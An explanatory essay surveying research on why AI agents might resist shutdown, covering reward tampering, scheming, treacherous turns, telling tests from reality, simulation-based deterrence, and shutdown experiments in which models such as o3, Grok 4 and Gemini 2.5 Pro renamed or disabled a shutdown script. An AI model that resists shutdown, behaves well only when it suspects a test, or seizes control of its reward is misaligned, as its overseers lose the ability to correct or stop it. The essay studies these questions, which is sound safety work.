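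Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, worked out a way to define the goal differently. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent first learn a model of its environment. The agent then uses that model to work out what is probably happening, and calculates utility from that instead of from its observations:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z), summed over every z.

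Here h is the history of what the agent has done and observed, q is its learned model, and z is one possible history of the model's hidden states. Suppose a delivery robot assigns an 80 per cent probability to its parcel being at the door and 20 per cent to it being in a ditch. If a delivered parcel is worth 1 and a lost one 0, the utility is 0.8. If the robot then tapes a photograph of a delivered parcel over its camera, the history includes the taping, so the model attributes the image to the photograph and the probability of delivery doesn't rise.

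Hibbard compares this with how people treat fiction. One of his motives is his dogs' happiness, which he judges from his beliefs about them even when he can't see them. When he watches a film, what he sees changes his beliefs about a make-believe world but not about his dogs.

He demonstrates the idea with two small worlds. In one, the agent gets one unit whenever it correctly predicts the next value of a switch. The switch keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it fakes its view of the switch, it loses track of the real value and averages 0.5, so it leaves its view alone.

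Hibbard acknowledges that the examples are not a general proof. In a world without chance events, an agent that had learned the rules perfectly could predict everything without looking, so it would have no reason to keep its observations accurate. Designers also have to describe what they care about before they know what the agent's model will contain. For example, Hibbard's utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy works only if the agent finds something in its model that matches John Smith and his health. A poor match could leave the agent with no usable goal, or with a goal about a different person.

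In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to generalise to a range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered from the agent's policy. This supports one of Hibbard's premises, but it doesn't establish that the agent's goal refers to anything in the model. For example, a reward agent could have an excellent model of the engineers and use it only to keep them away from the box.

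Hibbard's design prevents self-delusion, but an agent that cares about real parcels still has the reason to protect itself that Omohundro described. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) accepts that such an agent may protect itself, but insists that it should do so only when this raises expected utility. He worries that an agent with self-protection built into its program might see humans as potential threats and disable them as a precaution.

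His 2012 paper also proves that an agent of this general type won't change its own utility function, assuming that the environment can't read or write the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a definite improvement. But this result gives the agent no particular reason to keep one process running.

### A learner that can't tell the message from its meaning

In Hibbard's approach, the designers state the goal. Many systems instead learn their goal from rewards, which leaves open what the rewards are about. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue that reinforcement learning gives an agent a dangerous incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in its own reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) trace this incentive to an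 ambiguity in the agent's evidence.

Suppose people send an agent a reward over a wire, near 1 when a forest is healthy and near 0 when it is sick. The agent can explain its rewards as depending on the forest or on the number that arrives over the wire. As long as nobody interferes with the wire, every observation fits both explanations.

The agent could test the two explanations by making the wire carry a 1 while the forest is sick. If reward depends on the forest, the agent should record a 0. If reward depends on the wire, it should record a 1. It records a 1, and would do so whatever the state of the forest, because it always records the number that arrives. Cohen and colleagues say that "no observation can refute" the idea that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people.

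An agent may try the experiment even if it thinks this idea is unlikely. Suppose it gives the wire explanation a probability of only 10 per cent. Tending the forest earns 0.8 per step under either explanation, while faking the signal earns 1 if the wire explanation is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- If the forest is what matters, one step of faking loses 0.8.
- If the wire is what matters, the agent gains 0.2 now and at every later step. With γ at 0.99, that is worth 20.
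- The expected gain from trying is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.28.

So the agent tries it. But if γ is 0.5, the possible gain is worth only 0.4 and the agent expects to lose about 0.68, so it keeps tending the forest.

The full argument needs six assumptions, which in plain terms are these:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up explanations of its environment.
- It understands what it would gain and lose by learning more, and acts accordingly.
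- It has no strong built-in bias towards explanations about the world over explanations about the signal.
- Testing which explanation is right doesn't set it back much under either.
- If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

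The last two assumptions extend the argument from cheating to danger. An agent that controls its own signal can still make it slightly safer by guarding the wire against another kind of accident or another person who might cut it. It may never have enough protection. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion as competition for resources such as energy, which would leave people without enough to grow food. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) is more conditional, arguing that a sufficiently capable agent would probably recognise an incentive to escape oversight and keep control of its reward by force, if its available actions make this possible and several other assumptions hold.

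Critics object that an agent trained with rewards need not be trying to get them, the point that Krakovna and Kramar took from Turner's essay. A chess program might aim only to win and collect its reward as a side effect. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen accepts that this is possible for chess, where the agent can recognize a win without a reward signal. But he argues that an agent that keeps meeting new video games, and plays each one 50 times, has to form ideas about what produces reward and act on them to do well. Cohen thinks an agent that has found this strategy effective in new games would consider it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

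Cohen's critics answered that people play new games with prior ideas about what counts as success, and adjust those ideas as they go. Cohen considers this the same thing described in different words. It may well lead to the same play, but it needn't lead to the same behaviour outside the game. A player can use the score to learn the rules without wanting to edit the file that stores it.

Critics also note that people don't generally set out to maximise their own dopamine, and take this as evidence that a reward learner can end up caring about other things. Cohen answers that people are born with drives they didn't learn from reward, so they aren't a good model of a pure reward learner.

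Cohen's reply is strongest for agents that keep receiving rewards while they work and must learn from them. It is weaker for a system whose training has finished, because it has no reward signal left to seize. The assumption about bias is also open to doubt. Using deliberately optimistic figures, Cohen gives a 25 per cent chance that the assumption fails for at least 35 per cent of the relevant agents.

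### Goals about a simulated world

If an agent's goal can be about its inputs, it can also be about events in a simulation. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard proposes to use this for safety testing. One system observes the real world and learns a model of it. The agent under test then acts in a simulation based on that model until a fixed end time. Afterwards, people examine the finished run to see what kind of future the agent steers towards.

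Hibbard thinks a capable agent might work out that it is in such a test. If it cared about the real world, it might choose its simulated actions to manipulate the people who see them. He therefore defines its goal entirely in terms of simulated events. He argues that such an agent has no motive to behave well in the test just to be released. It would not try to escape into the real world, just as people, whose motives concern the real world, do not try to escape into a simulation.

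Hibbard allows one exception, which is that the agent might act in the real world as a means to its simulated goal. It could bribe its testers by promising to work for them in the real world if they change the simulation in its favour. A robot that cares about simulated parcels might offer to make its testers rich if they put a thousand more parcels on simulated doorsteps. Hibbard's remedy is to let nobody look until the simulation has finished, when the testers can no longer do anything for the agent. He adds that testers may be tempted even without an offer, since they will see how useful the agent could be.

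The bribe shows that defining a goal over a simulation doesn't by itself confine an agent to that simulation. The agent has no *final* goal in the real world, but it may have instrumental ones there. The rule against looking early makes the bribe useless.

Hibbard's rule doesn't deal with the fact that the simulation runs on a real computer. Suppose the agent delivers one simulated parcel per step in a planned run of 1,000 steps, and someone is about to cancel the run at step 400. The remaining 600 deliveries depend on the real computer staying on. If the agent knows this and can prevent the cancellation, it has a reason to do so, like Russell's coffee robot.

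Hibbard's rule makes it much harder for the agent to do anything, because it can't talk to the people who control the power. But a software flaw that let the agent control the computer would give it another way to act. Hibbard cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who concluded that information will inevitably flow in both directions between a simulated world and the real one.

A simulated goal does change which real events matter. If the testers save the run at step 400, switch the computer off for a week and then carry on, no simulated time passes during the break and the agent still makes all 600 deliveries. It has no reason to resist even a very long pause, as long as it expects them to resume. The earlier agent had a real deadline, so a week's pause made it lose its whole project. Hibbard's agent also loses nothing if the testers move the run to another machine, and it gains nothing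 by keeping the computer on after step 1,000. It does have a reason to stop the testers from cancelling the run before the end.

By contrast, pressing an off switch inside the simulation ends the simulated deliveries. An agent that cares about those deliveries has a reason to guard the switch even if it knows the switch isn't real. The robot described at the start had no such reason, because its goal was about real parcels. So knowing that a shutdown is simulated removes the incentive to resist it only if the agent's goal is about something outside the simulation.

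This also limits what people can learn from Hibbard's test about an agent they intend to release. To make that agent useful, they would have to give it a goal about the real world. That would restore the motive to mislead its testers, which the tested agent lacked.

### When training doesn't settle which world counts

Hibbard can write his agent's goal as a formula over simulated events. Engineers who train a robot in a simulator and then install its control program in a real machine are in a different position, because they get whatever goal the training produced. In the simulator, the robot might have learned to value any of the following:

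- a high reward signal
- simulated parcels on simulated doorsteps
- parcels on doorsteps in whatever world it happens to be in

These goals all fit the training equally well, so they all belong to what Krakovna and Kramar call the training-compatible goal set. They lead to different behavior once the robot reaches a real street. A robot that values the signal will deliver parcels only as long as that is the best way to get the signal. If it values only simulated parcels, it won't care about real ones. It might stop working, or it might work to get back to the simulator. If its goal applies to whatever world it is in, it will deliver real parcels and have a reason to guard a real off switch, as it would have guarded a simulated one.

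Nothing in the training rewards the robot for telling these goals apart, so the simplest guess is that it learns one that doesn't distinguish between worlds. Nobody has shown this in general, and training in a simulator can teach a system things that are true only there. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* notes that maximising reward in a simulation can produce a policy that exploits the simulation's errors and would earn little reward in the real world. If a simulator counted a new delivery every time a parcel bounced on a doorstep, the robot would learn to bounce parcels and might go on doing so in a real street. Its behaviour would reveal the flaw in the simulator, but not whether the robot valued bounces, deliveries or the signal.

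Engineers could test which possibility is right, for example by giving the robot a choice between a real delivery with no signal and a signal with no delivery. This is like moving the coin in CoinRun. The test works only if the robot believes the delivery on offer is real.

### Taking real outcomes out of the training

Designers could also try to build a system with no goal about the future of any world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called *Scientist AI*, which would explain observations and answer questions instead of pursuing goals. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Both are meant to represent their uncertainty, so that the system doesn't commit to one theory too early.

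An important part of the proposal is to isolate training from real-world outcomes. Suppose engineers instead trained a forecaster by publishing its forecasts and rewarding those that came true. A forecast that a bank will fail by Friday might start a run on the bank and so cause the failure. Training would then favour forecasts that influence people, and a system that learned to exploit this would have a reason to stay able to influence them. Bengio and colleagues want the right answer to depend on the data and the theories that explain them, so that the system can't improve its score by changing the world. If an answer alarmed people so much that they switched the system off, that wouldn't lower its score.

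If the training works as intended, the argument for self-preservation fails at its first step, because the system has no final goal about the future. It could still predict that its operators will shut it down next week and, if asked, describe ways to prevent the shutdown, but it would have no preference for preventing it.

A system trained without a reward for influence could still learn a goal of its own, for the same reason that a system trained in short episodes could still learn a long horizon. Bengio and colleagues rely on the system's design and training objective to make such a goal unlikely, and nobody has yet built such a system at the level of ability they have in mind.

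People could also make the question-answerer part of an agent by asking it which action would get the most parcels delivered, having a robot carry out the answer, and repeating this every few seconds. The combination would choose actions by their predicted effect on real deliveries, so it would have the usual reason to stay switched on, even though the part making the predictions had none. Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a check on agents like this. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. This would prevent shutdown resistance only if people counted disabling an off switch as a harm.

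## What happens when the agent cannot tell a test from reality?

An agent that cares only about real parcels has a reason to guard a real off switch but not a simulated one, so what it does depends on which kind it thinks it is facing. The decision problem below, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate this choice.

Suppose someone is about to shut the agent down. With probability p, the shutdown is real and permanent. Otherwise, the operators are testing how the agent reacts.

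| | The shutdown is real | The shutdown is a test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent resists | It succeeds with probability s, and success is worth V | The operators retrain it, which is worth 0 |
| The agent complies | It stops for good, which is worth 0 | The operators put it to use later, which is worth W |

W stands for real outcomes, because an agent that passes the test goes on to deliver real parcels. On average, resisting is worth p × s × V and complying is worth (1 − p) × W. The agent therefore resists if

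p > W/(sV + W).

Suppose V and W are both 100 and resisting works half the time. The agent then resists if it thinks the shutdown is more than two-thirds likely to be real. If W, the value of later use, is only 25, the threshold drops to one-third. If passing the test would gain the agent nothing, W is 0 and the agent resists if it thinks there is any chance that the shutdown is real.

The next table keeps W at 25 and compares different agents. The unsure agents face a test so realistic that they have the same evidence in it as they would in reality.

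| Agent | In a test | In a real shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Has no concept of tests, so p is always 1 | Resists | Resists |
| Always knows which it is facing | Complies | Resists |
| Unsure, with p at 0.2 | Complies | Complies |
| Unsure, with p at 0.5 | Resists | Resists |
| Values simulated outcomes as much as real ones | Resists | Resists |

The last agent resists even if it knows it is in a test. Guarding the simulated switch gives it a 50% chance of gaining 100 simulated units before the operators retrain it, which is worth 50 on average, while later use is worth only 25. If later use were worth 100, the agent would comply in a test it recognised.

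### Does telling them apart create the incentive?

All these agents would gain 50 units on average by resisting a real shutdown, whether or not they can recognise a test. The agent with no concept of tests therefore resists in tests as well as in reality. An agent that can tell the two apart can resist only real shutdowns and still gain what it would from passing tests.

An agent's ability to tell a test from reality can still determine whether it resists a real shutdown. With p at 0.2, the agent complies with a real shutdown because it judges that the shutdown is probably a test. If it learned to tell the two apart, it would resist real shutdowns and do better by its own standards. Complying every time is worth 20 units on average, while choosing correctly every time is worth 30, so the agent would give up as much as 10 units to find out which situation it is in.

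*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of awareness. The first is an AI's general understanding of how people train, test and deploy it. The second is a particular running copy's ability to work out whether it is currently in a test. The unsure agents in the table have only the first. This can make an agent cautious, as it does when p is 0.2, but the agent with p at 0.5 resists anyway. An agent with neither kind of awareness resists openly.

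A machine can also behave differently in tests without reasoning about whether it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to eliminate the ones that replicated fast, but measured replication only in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others, although none of them had reasoned about being measured. So accepting shutdown only during tests doesn't by itself show that a system is protecting a goal.

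### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, contains the best-known story of an AI that behaves well only for a time. In the story, driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A team then tests a far more capable system in a sandbox (an isolated environment), finds it cooperative, and releases it. Once the system is strong enough, it stops cooperating and starts to reshape the world according to its own goal. Bostrom calls this a *treacherous turn*.

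Whether an agent resists shutdown depends on its chance of succeeding as well as its ability to recognise tests. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes a level of capability past which an agent can resist its operators' attempts to shut it down or change its goals. In the decision problem, this corresponds to a rise in s, the probability that resistance succeeds. With V and W both at 100, an agent that would succeed one time in ten resists only if it is more than 91 per cent sure that the shutdown is real. If it would succeed nine times in ten, 53 per cent is enough. An agent that always puts the probability of a real shutdown at 70 per cent would therefore comply while weak and resist once strong, even if it had become no better at spotting tests.

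A weak agent has reason to hold back only while it has something to lose by resisting. An agent certain that its shutdown is real and permanent would try to stop it even with a 1 per cent chance of success, because it gains nothing by complying. The weak AI in Bostrom's story could lose something by resisting, since its operators will keep developing it as long as it cooperates.

Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, and in one of his variants the AI does not try to survive. If it expects its programmers to replace it with a new design that has a similar goal, it could be indifferent to its own end. It might even malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it, so that they trust the next system more. Such an AI would give up its process and its stored model to protect its goal, so it would show no resistance in a test that looked only for resistance to shutdown.

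In another variant, the AI's final goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and earns money, because those are the only means it has. Later it realises that it could implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Its early good behaviour was genuine, and early tests would have correctly measured what it was then inclined to do. It has something to hide only after it has thought of the electrodes and before it is able to implant them.

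### What a model would have to want and know

Bostrom shows how a treacherous turn could come about, without estimating how likely it is. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, tries to do so for systems trained with current methods. He uses *scheming* for doing well in training as a way of gaining power later, either for the AI itself or for other AIs. A model needs three things to scheme in this sense:

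- It understands that it is a model in training, what the training rewards, and roughly how the world works.
- It cares about what happens after the current episode ends.
- It believes that doing well in training will help it, or other AIs, gain power that serves those later goals.

Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the span of time over which training pushes the model to do well, which may be longer than the unit engineers call an episode. If a model cares only about the current episode, later use has no value to it, so it has no reason to scheme. It may still pretend to be well behaved to earn reward within that episode.

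The third requirement concerns the size of W. In what Carlsmith calls the classic story, a model does well in training to stop the training from changing its goal. This is worthwhile only if the goal survives the training and a model with that goal later gains enough power. Suppose the agent could achieve 1,000 units if it were ever free to pursue its goal. If the goal has a 40 per cent chance of surviving, and the agent would then have a 25 per cent chance of gaining that freedom, W is 100. If the goal's chance of surviving is only 20 per cent, W is 50, and the agent resists once it is more than 50 per cent sure that a shutdown is real, rather than more than 67 per cent.

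Carlsmith doubts both parts. Training continues to adjust a model after it has started to behave well strategically, and a model's goals may be too tangled up with its abilities to stay fixed while the abilities change. He also credits Katja Grace with noting that once a model does well whatever its goal is, training no longer keeps that goal fixed, so it may drift. A model that expects its goal to change has less reason to behave well strategically, but that doesn't make it safer to switch off. A lower W makes the agent more willing to resist, in tests as well as in reality, so its operators are more likely to find out in time.

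Some versions of the story work even if training changes the model's goal. For example, a model might value its own survival for its own sake and not mind if its other values change. It would then have a reason to please its trainers as long as they kept it running, even if they retrained it for something else. Carlsmith finds several of these versions more speculative, or says they require more specific goals.

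Carlsmith finds scheming plausible mainly because, if doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide range of goals would lead a model to do well for that reason, while relatively few would lead it to do well for other reasons. This resembles the arguments that count reward functions, and he sees a similar weakness in it. The number of goals that fit matters little if training pushes hard against most of them. Before a model understands its situation, training penalises any distant goal that reduces its reward now. A schemer must also spend effort working out why it should play along and looking for chances to stop, which may hurt its performance. Trainers could increase that burden, for example by giving models less time or by making real opportunities to escape harder to tell from traps.

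Carlsmith estimates the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model that is somewhat more capable than a human, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has been trained by standard methods on long, varied real-world tasks. He describes this as "just pulling a number from my gut". The estimate also assumes that the model is goal-directed, which is much of what Thorstad and others dispute.

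### Agents that nobody can safely test

If an agent behaves well in every test it recognises, a regulator can't rely on tests to decide whether to allow it. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) draws this conclusion about *long-term planning agents*, which choose between plans by how well they expect each to serve a goal over a long period. As in Cohen's earlier work on reward, the worry is that such an agent has a strong incentive to remove human control. Because tests are unlikely to reveal this incentive in a sufficiently capable agent, the paper proposes that governments forbid developers to build one and tightly control the resources needed for it.

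CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, says that testers have to give an agent an opportunity to escape human control to learn whether it would take it. If the opportunity is real, the agent may escape, while a fake one works only as long as the agent believes it is real. In a podcast from the Center for AI Policy, Cohen predicted that fake opportunities would work for a while and then fail with the first agent to recognise them. He said researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that the method works on the best agents of the day without learning anything about an agent that recognises the test.

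Cohen conceded in the same interview that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but he objected that nobody knows how to make those or how to verify that one has been made. He also accepted that the rule would stop some projects that would have turned out safe. Thorstad's objection applies here too, since an agent that gives its operators' wishes more weight than its own task would pass the test sincerely. But a regulator couldn't use test results alone to distinguish this agent from one that was behaving well only until the testing ended.

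Kovařík and colleagues raise a different objection, that tests can still be informative if their designers plan for a strategic agent. They use game theory to examine what conclusions a test result supports. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if every piece of code is secure. After release, people will use it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it has the goal of producing insecure code once released.

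The first row below gives their figures for a misaligned assistant that isn't strategic and writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time. The other two rows extend the example on the assumption that testers catch all insecure code and nobody checks the assistant after release.

| How a misaligned assistant behaves | Chance that it is misaligned, after 1,000 clean tests | Insecure pieces of code after release, if it is misaligned |
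|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 1 per cent | Less than 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Knows when it is in a test | 1 in 2 | 10,000 |
| Can't tell, and picks the rate that serves it best | About 27 per cent | About 10 |

An assistant that recognises tests passes all of them, so the company learns nothing. One that can't tell tests from real use has to misbehave at the same rate in both. Its best rate is 1 in 1,001, which gives it about a 37 per cent chance of passing. The tests still leave considerable doubt about what it wants, but they greatly reduce how much damage it does.

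This is encouraging for harms that build up gradually, but much less so for escape or shutdown resistance, where one success may be enough. An agent that tries to disable its off switch on ten occasions out of 10,000 could still escape human control permanently. So the argument from Cohen and Kolt's group is strongest for the kind of agent they have in mind, one that can take control permanently and recognise a test.

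### Uncertainty as a restraint

An assistant that can't tell a test from reality holds back because any request might be a test. Some researchers have asked whether people could produce this restraint on purpose.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study this question using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other agent gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two agents that care only about their own payoff both defect and get 1.

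Letting the agents watch a simulation of their own encounter before they choose doesn't help by itself. Agents who have just watched the simulation know that they are the real ones and that nobody will see their choice in time to respond to it, so they defect. In the recursive version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1 per cent, that the machine won't run another simulation. Each agent sees zero or more simulations below it and can't tell whether anyone is watching from a level above.

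An agent that cannot tell a test from reality may know exactly how the arrangement works but not which of the two it is in. Philosophers call this *self-locating* uncertainty. In this set-up, an agent about to choose has a 1 per cent chance of being real. The agents care only about real payoffs, but a simulated choice affects what the real agents see and therefore what they do.

Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. Cooperating then gives an agent 3. If it defects, it gets 5 in the 1 per cent of cases where it is real. Otherwise the agents above it see the defection and also defect, and its real counterpart gets 1. Defecting therefore gives an average of 1.04, so the agent cooperates. With these payoffs, it cooperates whenever its chance of being simulated is above one-half.

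Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game is equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly with no known last round. A drawback is that repeated games also allow outcomes in which one side exploits the other. For example, one agent could demand that the other accept a bad deal whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. Uncertainty about being simulated gives an agent a reason to do what its observers will reward, whether or not that is good for anyone else.

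The arrangement also depends on a simulation that closely matches reality. An AI receives its inputs as a stream of bits, and in principle engineers can make the simulated stream identical to the real one. In an example from Kovarik's group, Alice and Bob want to coordinate their donations to a charity. They give their programs to Cecile, who runs the simulations and donates the amounts that the top-level programs choose. Because the programs receive only a list of numbers, they can't tell which copy is real. If they had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. A convincing simulation becomes harder to build the more an agent interacts with the world.

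Evidence that testers can't fake therefore weakens the restraint. Suppose nine out of ten shutdowns that an agent faces are tests, and V and W are both 100. With no other evidence, the agent complies, because p is 0.1, below the threshold of two-thirds. It will resist if it sees something more than 18 times as likely in a real shutdown as in a test. Running more tests raises that figure, to 198 if 99 out of 100 shutdowns are tests. However, agents that spend months on a real project may come across evidence that strong, and they also have the most to lose from a real shutdown.

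### Anthropic capture

Bostrom considered an AI that suspects its whole world is a simulation. If the AI thinks it may well be in one, and has modest, easily satisfied goals, it may behave in whatever way it expects its simulators to reward. Bostrom calls this *anthropic capture*, and Habdank (2026) summarises the idea in *A testable framework for AI alignment*. It can happen even if nobody builds a simulation, because the AI only has to think that it might be in one.

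The condition about modest goals matters a great deal. Suppose an AI has a one-in-two chance of success if it resists. If its goal is worth at most 100 units and simulators could satisfy it completely, then V and W are equal, and the AI complies unless it is more than two-thirds sure that its world is real. But if the value of its goal keeps growing with the resources it controls, it might value control of the real world at 1,000,000 units and expect no more than 100 from simulators. It would then resist if it thought there was more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance that its world was real.

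The AI also has to guess what its simulators want. Habdank cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that people who might be living in a simulation should live more for today, try to be more entertaining and care less about others. An AI could reach similar conclusions. Suppose it thinks 70 per cent of possible simulators reward compliance with shutdown and 30 per cent reward defiance equally. With V and W at 100, its threshold falls from 67 to 44 per cent. If it thinks the two kinds are equally common, the possibility of a simulation gives it no reason to comply.

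Another weakness concerns agents that give no weight to events inside a simulation. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined restraining a villain called Dr. Evil by creating simulated copies of him and threatening to torture them. The real Dr. Evil can't be sure he isn't one of the copies, so he has a reason to give in. Kovarik's group points out that the threat has no effect on an agent that cares only about the real world, even if that agent is itself in the simulation. A simulation can influence such an agent only if the agent's actions there change something outside it, as they do in the recursive game and in a test that leads to later use.

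### Simulation Theology

In his own proposal, *Simulation Theology*, Habdank tries to supply the missing purpose. He would give an AI a constructed worldview in which our universe is a training simulation and human lives provide the training data. The being that runs the simulation sees everything in it and would end it if humanity stopped being useful. The AI can't leave the simulation, so it would end too. Harming people, or forcing them all to live alike, would therefore endanger the AI's existence.

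On this account, a harmful plan is irrational if

credence × risk × loss > gain,

where the credence is how likely the AI thinks the worldview is to be true, the risk is the chance that the plan provokes an intervention or the end of the simulation, and the loss is the value the AI places on the simulation's continuing. With a credence of 5 per cent, a risk of 20 per cent and a loss of 1,000 units, the AI would give up any plan that gained it less than 10. If its credence fell to 0.5 per cent, it would give up only plans that gained less than 1.

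Habdank argues that the AI can't know how much harm the simulation's owner will tolerate, so it can't assume that any risk is safely small. But not knowing a probability doesn't make it high. The AI could just as easily imagine an owner who would reward the plan, and unless it found one owner more believable than the other, the two possibilities would cancel out. Habdank openly says he chose the protective version because it serves alignment. He also thinks designers should tell the AI that the worldview is a construction and that its central premise is unproven. This is honest, but it may weaken the AI's belief in the premise, which the deterrent depends on.

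The proposal uses self-preservation as a restraint, whereas most work on shutdown tries to weaken it. Habdank notes that the proposal gives the AI no reason to resist being switched off, because shutting down one system doesn't end the simulation. That holds for an AI that values the simulation's continuation, but one that valued its own running time for its own sake would still have its usual reason to resist. Habdank also warns that an AI might become convinced that its own work keeps the simulation worth running. He answers that no agent inside the simulation could know this, so the AI should accept a shutdown if it is legitimate or if the AI is unsure whether it is.

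Nobody has yet trained a model on this worldview. Habdank proposes comparing such a model with others trained only to believe in an observer, only to expect punishment, or to follow the same rules without the story behind them. If the rules alone worked as well, he would prefer them.

Doubts about reality can also make an agent less careful. Suppose a delivery robot loses 100 units if it injures a real pedestrian and nothing if it injures a simulated one. It is 90 per cent sure that it is in a simulator where testers score only its speed. A shortcut would injure a pedestrian but, if this is a test, would also improve the robot's chances of being kept in use, an improvement worth 15 units to it. The robot expects to gain 13.5 units and lose 10, so it takes the shortcut, despite a 10 per cent chance of injuring a real person.

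## Do current AI agents act to keep themselves running?

A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and edit files. Nobody has written down its final goals, unlike those of the agents in these examples, so researchers have to infer them from its behaviour. At least four things could lead it to block a shutdown. It might value staying on for its own sake, or only as a means of finishing its task. It might be imitating the people and fictional machines in its training text, who usually try to survive. Or its instructions might have left it unsure what its operators wanted.

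An experimenter can try to separate these explanations by changing the circumstances of the shutdown:

| Why the agent might resist | Shutdown comes after the task is done | Operators clearly put shutdown first | A better system will take over the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival is a final goal | Resists | Resists, unless it cares more about obeying | Resists |
| Survival helps with the task | Complies | Resists, unless it cares more about obeying | Complies |
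| It imitates human text | Depends on the role | Depends on the role | Depends on the role |
| Its instructions are unclear | Complies | Complies | Complies, if told that it should |

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research published the best-known experiment in 2026, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script that shut the model down. The team counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The shutdown would stop the running process but leave the stored model intact.

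The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its work brought its rate to 67 per cent. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

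Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. ScienceAlert reports that Palisade's researchers similarly attribute the resistance to a drive to complete the assigned task, not a will to survive.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested this explanation in 2025, after Palisade released its early results. For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the experiment from Palisade's transcripts and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model's next action was the request that would shut it down.

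| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after it submits its answers | 100% |

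Gemini didn't sabotage the script in every run outside the 7 per cent. It often tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the script. In the 16 per cent of runs where it didn't comply at once despite the advance instruction, its actions ranged from listing files to renaming the script or removing the permission needed to run it. In its written reasoning in these cases, it always mentioned finishing the task, or at least not losing its progress.

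OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, across 500 runs each. Even with no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

The last version is evidence against survival being a strong final goal, since a model that valued its own running time would have as much to lose after submitting its answers as before. But the result doesn't show whether the earlier resistance came from an instrumental reason or an unclear instruction, because neither applies once the task is finished.

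Google DeepMind added the message about a wipe and replacement to instructions that already produced full compliance, to see whether higher stakes would bring the resistance back. They didn't. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* treats the message as something that made the models comply, but because the models already complied without it, the experiment can't show that they accept shutdown more readily when they expect a successor.

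Palisade also tried clearer instructions, but they didn't remove the resistance completely. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording in their environment and confirmed that it worked less well than their own. They concluded that behaviour in this environment depends too much on wording for anyone to measure a mild preference for survival, though there might be one.

### Ambiguous instructions, or a reason to finish?

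One commenter on the DeepMind post disagreed that "ambiguous instructions" explained the models' behavior. In the commenter's view, the models had reasoned that they couldn't finish their task if they were shut down, and a clear order stopped them from acting on that reasoning because, for now, they give more weight to following instructions. The order also covered only shutdown. Operators would need another order for every other unwanted action that could help with a task, and they couldn't list them all.

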